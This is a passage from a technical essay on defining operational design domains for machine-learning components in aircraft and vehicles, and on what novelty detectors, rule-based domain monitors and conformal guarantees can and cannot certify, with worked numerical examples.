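Even this scheme, which starts from data, distinguishes rare conditions from forbidden ones, so the flight at 49 m is still inside the domain.

EASA's "novelty" is narrower than the machine-learning term. It means the written domain lacks a parameter, and EASA wants someone to analyse the case before adding it to the domain. For the taped lens, the missing parameter could be blur. EASA lists brightness, contrast and blur as examples of parameters that developers may add for the learned component even if the aircraft's domain doesn't mention them.

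Cappi and colleagues similarly define the domain for runway detection at two levels, the landing system and the image. They translate flight conditions into properties that developers can check in each image. For example, a limit on the aircraft's distance from the runway becomes a minimum runway width in the image. If the limit is 3 nautical miles, a 45 m wide runway spans about 0.46° at that distance, or 19 pixels for a camera with 40 pixels per degree.

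This makes a dataset much easier to check, but the translation doesn't work in reverse. A runway 60 m wide also spans 19 pixels at 4 nautical miles. Unless the monitor is given the runway's width, it will accept that image even though the aircraft is too far away.

### Drawing a region around recorded conditions

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the whole boundary from records of operating conditions. Each record is a point *x* with one coordinate for each parameter. Their open-source tool, autoSAFE, works as follows:

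1. Take records that people have labelled as inside or outside the domain, and set some of the inside records aside.
2. Merge the remaining inside records that are indistinguishable at the resolution of the recording equipment, so that a long hover doesn't count as thousands of separate points.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining inside record, *x*_i. The function equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance:

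   *α*_i(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ_k (*x*_k − *x*_ik)² / *σ*_ik²)

4. Set the widths *σ*_ik from the distance to the nearest other record. Closely spaced records get wide functions that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones.
5. Combine the functions into one score, which is high if *x* is close to any record:

   *α*(*x*) = 1 − Π_i (1 − *α*_i(*x*))

6. If the score is too high at a record labelled outside, narrow the function that contributes most, and repeat until it is low enough.
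7. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold *ζ* that excludes at most a given share of future inside records. A condition is in the domain if *α*(*x*) ≥ *ζ*.

If altitude is the only parameter, with records at 30, 32 and 34 m and a width of 2 m for each function, the score is 0.99 at 33 m and 0.01 at 40 m. With a threshold of 0.5, the learned domain includes 33 m but excludes 40 m, though both are within the written limits of 20 to 50 m.

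Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mathematically close to a novelty detector that estimates density. The main difference is that it scores altitudes and speeds instead of pixels. They avoid neural networks because a learned detector would need its own domain and safety argument. Their method also produces the same region regardless of the order of the records, which makes the region easier for a regulator to reproduce.

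### How much of a known domain the method recovers

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, including one made of two separate discs. They measured the overlap between the true and learned regions as a share of the area the two covered together. This share was 0.86 for their method and 0.49 for the convex hull, which wrongly includes the space between the discs.

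In five dimensions the result depended heavily on the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the domain. With the threshold chosen as in step 7, it excluded at least 93.6% of outside points in tests on three shapes, including the five-dimensional one.

They then studied two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Each has a written domain, which gives ranges for quantities such as relative altitude and time to closest approach. For each system, they derived a domain from recorded states and compared it with the written one at a million test points. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of future records.

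| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of accepted points that were inside the written domain | over 99% | over 99% |
| Share of points inside the written domain that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The learned domains almost never went beyond the written ones, but they rejected 41% and 54% of the permitted conditions in the test. This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies to new records that resemble the old ones, and large parts of the written domains contained no records.

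Christensen and colleagues reply that the low acceptance rates reflect these empty parts rather than a failure to reconstruct the region that the data cover. This defends the algorithm but counts against using the reconstructed region as the domain, because an aircraft could obey every approved limit and still be classed as outside. Half the test points were placed near recorded states, so the acceptance rate would probably have been even lower if the points had been spread evenly over the written domain.

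Some parameters also don't behave like ordinary distances. The horizontal system uses the bearing to the other aircraft, which runs from −180° to 180°. Bearings of −179° and 179° are only 2° apart, but the method treats them as 358° apart.

### Stray records and forbidden regions

The formula cannot reject a stray record. At the record itself, *α*_i = 1, so one factor in the product is zero and the combined score is 1, however narrow the function. If the runway team had used all its images to define the landing domain, each of the 4,344 views outside the approach cone could have wrongly added a small region to it.

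The remedy is to label such records as outside the domain, but this requires knowing where the boundary is. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues excluded encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from closest approach. The method accepted 4.2% of test points in this region when records from it were left out of the training data, and 0.55% when they were included and labelled as outside. A convex hull accepted 54.7% of the test points there.

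This is a good result for the method, but the team chose the forbidden region. If they had left its 62,192 records among the inside ones, the method would have included those conditions in the domain. Christensen and colleagues say that the method keeps unsafe conditions inside the domain if they appear in the records and excludes valid conditions that don't. They haven't yet tested the method with wrongly labelled records.

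### Adding probabilities to a written domain

autoSAFE merges repeated records, so the frequency of a condition does not affect the shape of the region, although it can affect the threshold. The method therefore captures something like EASA's range but discards much of the distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does almost the opposite.

Modellers first describe the domain as an ontology, a structured list of the things in it and their properties. Wiesbrock's main example is an automatic train, whose ontology covers tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. The list divides all situations into classes, such as a regional line with a tight curve and a particular signal. The modellers then specify how often each property occurs and how properties depend on one another. An algorithm uses this information to calculate a probability for every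 class.

The probabilities are needed for testing. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. A written domain that only permits both animals doesn't determine which figure is right.

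With the right proportions, testers can also work out when to stop testing. If a system passes 2,995 independent tests drawn from the model without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A system that failed exactly 0.1% of the time would have only a 5% chance (0.999²⁹⁹⁵) of passing them all.

The modellers should keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that any approximation of the true frequencies is better than none. However, a wrong approximation can be worse than none. A tester who wrongly assumed nine dogs for every cat would get 86%, whereas equal numbers of each would give 90%, much closer to the truth.

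Wiesbrock doesn't take the probabilities from the training data, because one use of the model is to check whether those data are balanced. A test that relies on the training data can't reveal that they are biased.

### When the data define their own standard

The same problem affects a domain learned from data. EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the domain for the intended application. If the domain is defined as the region around the data, nearly every dataset covers it and so counts as complete. Christensen and colleagues accept that their method cannot show that a domain is appropriate without an independent description to compare it with.

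Nor does a distribution over operating parameters determine the distribution over images. Write *v* for the parameters, such as altitude and weather. Then

*p*(*x*) = Σ_v *p*(*x* | *v*) *p*(*v*)

Matching the altitudes and weather in the training data fixes *p*(*v*), but *p*(*x* | *v*), the distribution of images under given conditions, can still change, for example if the drone flies over long grass instead of concrete. A monitor of the parameters would detect no difference, but a novelty detector might flag every image. Defining the domain by recorded parameters therefore reduces the disagreement between the two monitors but doesn't eliminate it.

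EASA warns that checking parameters alone might be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background. One method it describes takes a whole dataset and returns the probability that the dataset is in-distribution. That could help developers check their data before approval, but it doesn't determine whether a single frame came from inside the domain.

### Permission has to be given

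Suppose a drone approved for flights up to 50 m strays to 60 m on a few windy days. If the developers add those flights to the records labelled as inside the domain and recalculate the boundary, the domain will include 60 m even though no one approved it. Christensen and colleagues count easy updating as an advantage of learned domains, but they leave control of the updates to future work.

The flights might show that the detector works well at 60 m, but not whether the airspace authority allows flights at 60 m or who would be responsible if the drone hit another aircraft. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask developers what a system should not be used for. Developers can't work this out from records of past use, since those may include uses they should rule out.

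EASA's concept paper requires experts to review the domain's parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. Christensen and colleagues describe their learned domain as "one reproducible evidence artifact within a broader safety case". They intend it to support domains written by experts and don't propose to replace the expert review.

The method is useful in that role because experts can write the domain, derive a second one from the data and examine where the two disagree. For the vertical collision-avoidance system, this comparison would show them which permitted conditions have no nearby records. They could collect more data there or propose a tighter limit, which EASA allows when a model performs well enough in only part of the system's domain. If any records fall outside the written limits, the experts could remove them, keep them for testing, or ask the authority to extend the domain.

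## What can each kind of monitor certify?

An authority that approves a domain will also want evidence about the monitors that enforce it. Developers can offer a mathematical guarantee for a novelty detector, but it limits false alarms, whereas a safety argument depends mostly on a limit on misses. They can verify the rules of a domain monitor, but the result covers only the conditions that the rules check.

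### A guarantee on false alarms

A method called conformal inference can give any novelty score a guaranteed false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure. Developers set aside *n* familiar images, the calibration set, which they did not use to fit the detector. For a new image *x*, they count the calibration images that score at least as high and compute a conformal p-value:

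*u*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration images *x*_i with *s*(*x*_i) ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when *u*(*x*) ≤ *α*, where *α* is the false alarm rate that the developers are willing to accept. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, then

probability that *u*(*x*) ≤ *α* is at most *α*

Images are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution.

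With 999 calibration images and *α* = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the new image has one of the ten highest scores among all 1,000. Each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to be in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. This holds however the score is computed. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit on the false alarm rate, which shows that the rate is almost exactly *α* when no two scores are equal.

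If a camera takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. These would come in bursts because consecutive frames are alike, but their expected number would be the same. If one image in 10,000 were truly novel, there would be about 11 novel images an hour, and 99% of the alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every novel image.

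For a landing aircraft, a false alarm rate per approach is more useful than one per image. A two-minute approach contains 3,600 images, so a 1% rate per image would produce an average of 36 false alarms. With a 1% rate per approach, at most one ordinary approach in 100 would have any. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar per-run guarantee to monitor robots for signs of failure. It sets a threshold for each time step from recordings of successful runs, so that the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run is at most *α*. To apply this to landing, the calibration data must consist of whole approaches. A 1% rate would require at least 99 of them, because the smallest possible p-value with *n* approaches is 1/(*n* + 1).

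The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, but a real team has only one. With 999 calibration images and an intended false alarm rate of 1%, the actual long-run rate has a 90% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.6%, and a 46% chance of being above 1%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for the team's own calibration set with a probability the team chooses. For a single threshold, there is a simpler correction. If the team sets the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth, it can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, but the detector will miss more novel images.

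Monitors that combine evidence from many images can also raise more false alarms than intended. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool p-values. When the test pools three times as many images as a large calibration set contains, an intended false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. With 1,000 calibration images, a camera taking 30 images a second would reach that ratio after 100 seconds. The calculation assumes that the new images are independent, which video frames are not.

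Exchangeability can fail while the aircraft is still in its domain, as it probably did at the test runways in the landing experiment. A conformal threshold calibrated only on images of the training runways would have had no guarantee there. To get a guarantee, the team would have to sample many runways and treat each runway, rather than each image, as one example.

### Why no detection rate follows

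Suppose a detector ignores the image and uses a random number as its score. Conformal calibration can still hold its false alarm rate on familiar images to 1%, but the detector then also rejects only 1% of images from outside the training distribution. A guaranteed false alarm rate is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 99%.

A sensible score can fail just as badly on particular inputs. If someone mounted the runway camera upside down, the four image statistics would not change. The detector would therefore raise alarms as often as before at any threshold, even though the training data contained no upside-down runways.

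*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that every such test has blind spots of this kind. A detector reduces an image to a score, and many different images can share a score, so a distribution that differs from the training distribution can still produce the same distribution of scores. On that distribution, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and the detector does no better than chance. This holds even if developers know the training distribution perfectly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must specify which outside distributions matter before they can claim that a detector works.

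Assuming that no image can come from both inside and outside the training distribution removes the overlap that limits every test of the input, but the detector still has to learn the boundary from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training sample grows, for every pair of inside and outside distributions under consideration.

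If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable by any non-trivial family of detectors. Without overlap, it is still not learnable by a family with three properties:

- Its capacity to fit arbitrary labels is limited (a finite VC dimension).
- For any input, it contains a detector that rejects that input.
- Its detectors can accept arbitrarily many inputs.

Fang and colleagues found that, for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so the result gives no practical sample size. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the paper, also covers functions that rank inputs and again finds that learnability requires special conditions.

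*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the restrictions on the family of detectors and lets the necessary sample size vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between the two distributions is not enough to make OOD detection learnable. Any finite set of familiar images is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an unseen image can be in-distribution under one pair and out-of-distribution under another.

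Detection becomes learnable if we assume that every outside input is more than a distance *r* from every possible inside input. Anything within *r* of a training image then can't be outside. A detector that accepts only such inputs never misses an outside one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

A safety engineer would want this certificate, but it assumes a gap between inputs inside and outside the domain, and the limits of a written domain rarely leave one. Images taken at 49.9 m and 50.1 m are practically the same, yet only the first is within a 50 m limit. A gap is much more plausible between images of animals and images of house numbers. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable when outside images clearly differ in content and style. The theory therefore supports detection on some popular benchmarks better than it supports detection at the edge of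 a written domain.

### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

The Nuremberg example shows that a low novelty score does not certify that a situation is in the domain. It also does not certify that the model's output is correct, even if the novelty detector makes no mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which test images were familiar, so they could accept all of those and reject the rest. They paired each of three familiar collections with nine outside datasets, making 27 pairs. The outside images showed new classes in a third of the pairs, were brightened, blurred or pixelated in another third, and were altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail, in the rest. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 experiments.

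In the 18 experiments with new classes, the perfect novelty detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share when the outside images were altered or attacked. The errors it missed were on familiar images. In the experiments with altered images, it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors a novelty detector catches depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of 10,000 familiar images and all of 10,000 images from new classes. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images from new classes, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Novel inputs are probably much rarer on the road than in these tests, so 93% may be far too optimistic for a vehicle.

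Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 experiments. The monitor that was best at recognising outside images was not always the best at catching errors. They recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches, which is easy to measure on labelled images. One of the monitors draws boxes around recorded features. They found that leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

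### Testing whether accepted inputs are inside the domain

Cheng and colleagues require that every input a detector accepts lie within the specified domain. A single accepted input from outside the domain shows that a detector fails this requirement, but no finite number of tests can prove that the detector meets it. They therefore suggest statistical hypothesis tests, which can show that violations are rare.

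To run such a test, a team first collects inputs that another source, such as position records, shows to be outside the domain. It then fixes the detector and its threshold and counts the misses, which are the inputs the detector accepts. As with Wiesbrock's stopping rule, a team that finds no misses in 2,995 independent samples can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

To allow one miss and still support the same claim, the team would have to plan a larger test of about 4,740 samples. If it adjusts the threshold after seeing a miss, it needs new samples, because it has fitted the detector to the old ones.

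The samples must also be independent. Suppose the 2,995 images came from 40 drives, and the images within each drive were so similar that the detector either caught all of them or missed all of them. The team would then have only 40 independent samples, and finding no misses would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 7.2%.

The result applies only to the mix of situations sampled. If 30 of the 2,995 images showed night driving, the team could claim only that the miss rate at night was below 9.5%. If none came from Nuremberg, the test would provide no evidence about Nuremberg.

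A detector that rejects everything also meets the requirement, since it accepts nothing from outside. Developers therefore have to report the loss of availability along with the miss rate.

Cheng and colleagues set requirements for correctness that a team can test independently of the one about domain membership. The network's error rate should be below a chosen limit whenever it is certain of its prediction, and the detector should reject any input on which the network is uncertain. To measure certainty, they suggest adding small random changes to an image and checking the network's predictions for the altered copies, because the network's own confidence can be too high.

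### What a checked rule establishes

Most domain monitors are rule-based. Dario and colleagues consider this an advantage because a rule that compares a few measurements with fixed limits is simple enough to verify.

The proof for the drone's altitude limits is short. Suppose the measurement error *e* is never more than 5 m in either direction, and the monitor accepts only readings *ĥ* from 25 to 45 m. The true height is *ĥ* − *e*, so it must be between 20 and 50 m. This range holds for every accepted image, including those unlike anything in training.

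The proof covers only readings whose error is within the 5 m limit. With the bell curve assumed earlier, about 1.2% of errors exceed that limit. If readings could be half a second old, the developers would also have to add a metre to the margin, because a drone descending at 2 m/s drops that far in half a second.

If the monitor checks several attributes, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one is at most the sum of the individual chances. With six attributes and a chance of at most 0.1% for each, the total is at most 0.6%. This limit holds even if the sensor errors are related.

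The verified rules cover only the attributes they check, so a drone at a permitted height may still be in fog that no rule excludes. The 50 m limit may also be a mistake. Nor do the rules guarantee that the model is right inside the domain. In the landing experiment, the network was wrong on 19.6% of the images that the domain monitor accepted.

### Using a safety proof that assumes domain membership

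Safety arguments often have the form "if the vehicle is inside its domain, the model's error rate is at most 0.01%". To apply this to a vehicle in service, developers also need to know how often it leaves the domain and how often the monitor misses a departure.

An error without an alarm can occur either inside or outside the domain. Inside, the rate of such errors can't exceed the model's error rate. Outside, the worst case is that the model is always wrong, so every missed exit counts as an error. This gives an upper limit on the residual hazard:

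residual hazard ≤ in-domain error rate + exit rate × miss rate

Suppose the in-domain error rate is 0.0001, 1% of inputs come from outside the domain, and the monitor misses 79% of these, like the best single-image test in the Munich example. Then

residual hazard ≤ 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0080

The limit is 80 times the error rate established inside the domain. Without a monitor, the limit would be 0.0101, so this monitor reduces it by only about a fifth. A monitor that reads a satellite receiver and misses 0.1% of exits from the domain would reduce the limit to 0.00011.

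The model may still work on some inputs outside the domain. If it were wrong on only 30% of those the monitor missed, the limit would fall to about 0.0025. But developers would need evidence for the 30% figure, and to get it they would have to assess the model outside the domain they built it for.

The exit rate is hard to obtain from the monitor's own records. In the example, 1% of inputs are genuine exits, but the monitor would correctly detect exits in only 0.21% of inputs. With a false alarm rate of 1%, more than four fifths of its alarms would be false. Developers need an independent record of where the vehicle went and in what conditions.

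The in-domain error rate depends on how often each input occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, include this in their definition:

error rate = Σ over inputs *x* of *O*(*x*) × [1 if the model is wrong on *x*, otherwise 0]

The operational profile, *O*(*x*), is the probability of meeting input *x* in service. Bensalem and colleagues argue that formal verification can't currently establish a large network's error rate over this profile, because the methods handle only small networks or changes to a few input values. They recommend statistical guarantees instead. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.0001, a team would have to test 29,956 independent inputs drawn from the operational profile and find no errors.

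The runway network is nowhere near this level. With its in-domain error rate of 0.196, the limit on residual hazard would be about 0.204 in the example, and even a perfect domain monitor would reduce it only to 0.196. Developers should therefore find out which term is larger before deciding whether to improve the monitor or the model. (The 0.196 counts single images with a strict overlap requirement, so it isn't the chance of a failed landing.)

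### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A formal safety proof for a vehicle usually rests on several assumptions, including some that no sensor can check directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) consider proofs about systems controlled by neural networks. These proofs assume that the system starts in a suitable state, moves as its equations predict and has sensor errors within known limits. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a novelty alarm has no clear connection to such a proof. For instance, it isn't obvious how much an unfamiliar image of a stop sign weakens a guarantee against collisions.

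Engineers can monitor the assumptions behind a safety proof. They first prove that the system is safe if all the assumptions hold. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded data so that, for example, an assumption with a confidence of 0.9 holds about 90% of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

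The simplest way to combine confidences in separate assumptions is to multiply them. If two independent assumptions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, both hold with probability 0.72. If the assumptions may be related, that probability can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. Multiplying underestimates it when the assumptions tend to hold or fail together, and overestimates it when one tends to fail while the other holds.

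Ruchkin and colleagues derive a lower limit that applies when an engineer sees only the product, *x*. Neither confidence can exceed 1, so each must be at least *x*. If both monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent for a given value of *x*, then

probability that both assumptions hold ≥ *x*²

A product of 0.99 guarantees a probability of at least 0.98, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. If each monitor's confidence can be wrong by up to 0.05, the lower bound for a product *x* becomes (*x* − 0.05)², which is 0.81 when *x* is 0.95.

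The approach was tested on two simulated systems. An underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill in time, and an underwater vehicle, one of whose fins sometimes got stuck, had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. The assumptions were relevant to safety, since when they did not hold, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in only 6%.

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
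|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| AUROC for predicting safety, better single monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for predicting safety, product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Largest overstatement of safety by the product | 18 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the confidences into ten bands and compared each band's average with how often the system was safe, to find the largest overstatement. Squaring the product made the monitor cautious in every band for the underwater vehicle, but it barely reduced the overstatement for the car. Errors of this size are far too large to support a claim about rates such as 0.0001. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than a final judgment on safety.

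### Claims, evidence and gaps

The table lists the claims that developers can make, using the numbers from the examples above.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The novelty detector rejects at most 1% of familiar images, on average over calibration sets | A conformal threshold and calibration images exchangeable with those in service | The miss rate, and the false alarm rate at new places or in new seasons |
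| The novelty detector misses fewer than 0.1% of inputs from outside the domain | No misses in 2,995 independent samples from outside | Kinds of exit that are rare or absent in the sample |
| The drone is between 20 and 50 m above the ground | A verified rule, a 5 m margin and a proven limit on measurement error | Conditions without a rule, mistakes in the written domain and model errors |
| The model is wrong on fewer than 0.01% of inputs inside the domain | No errors in 29,956 independent inputs drawn from the operational profile | A different mix of conditions in service, and any retrained model |
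| At most 0.8% of inputs produce an error without an alarm | Upper limits on the in-domain error rate, the exit rate and the miss rate | Changes in how often or in what way the vehicle leaves its domain |
| Both assumptions of a safety proof hold with a probability of at least 98% | Perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 0.99 and independent assumptions | Calibration in new conditions, and assumptions without a monitor |
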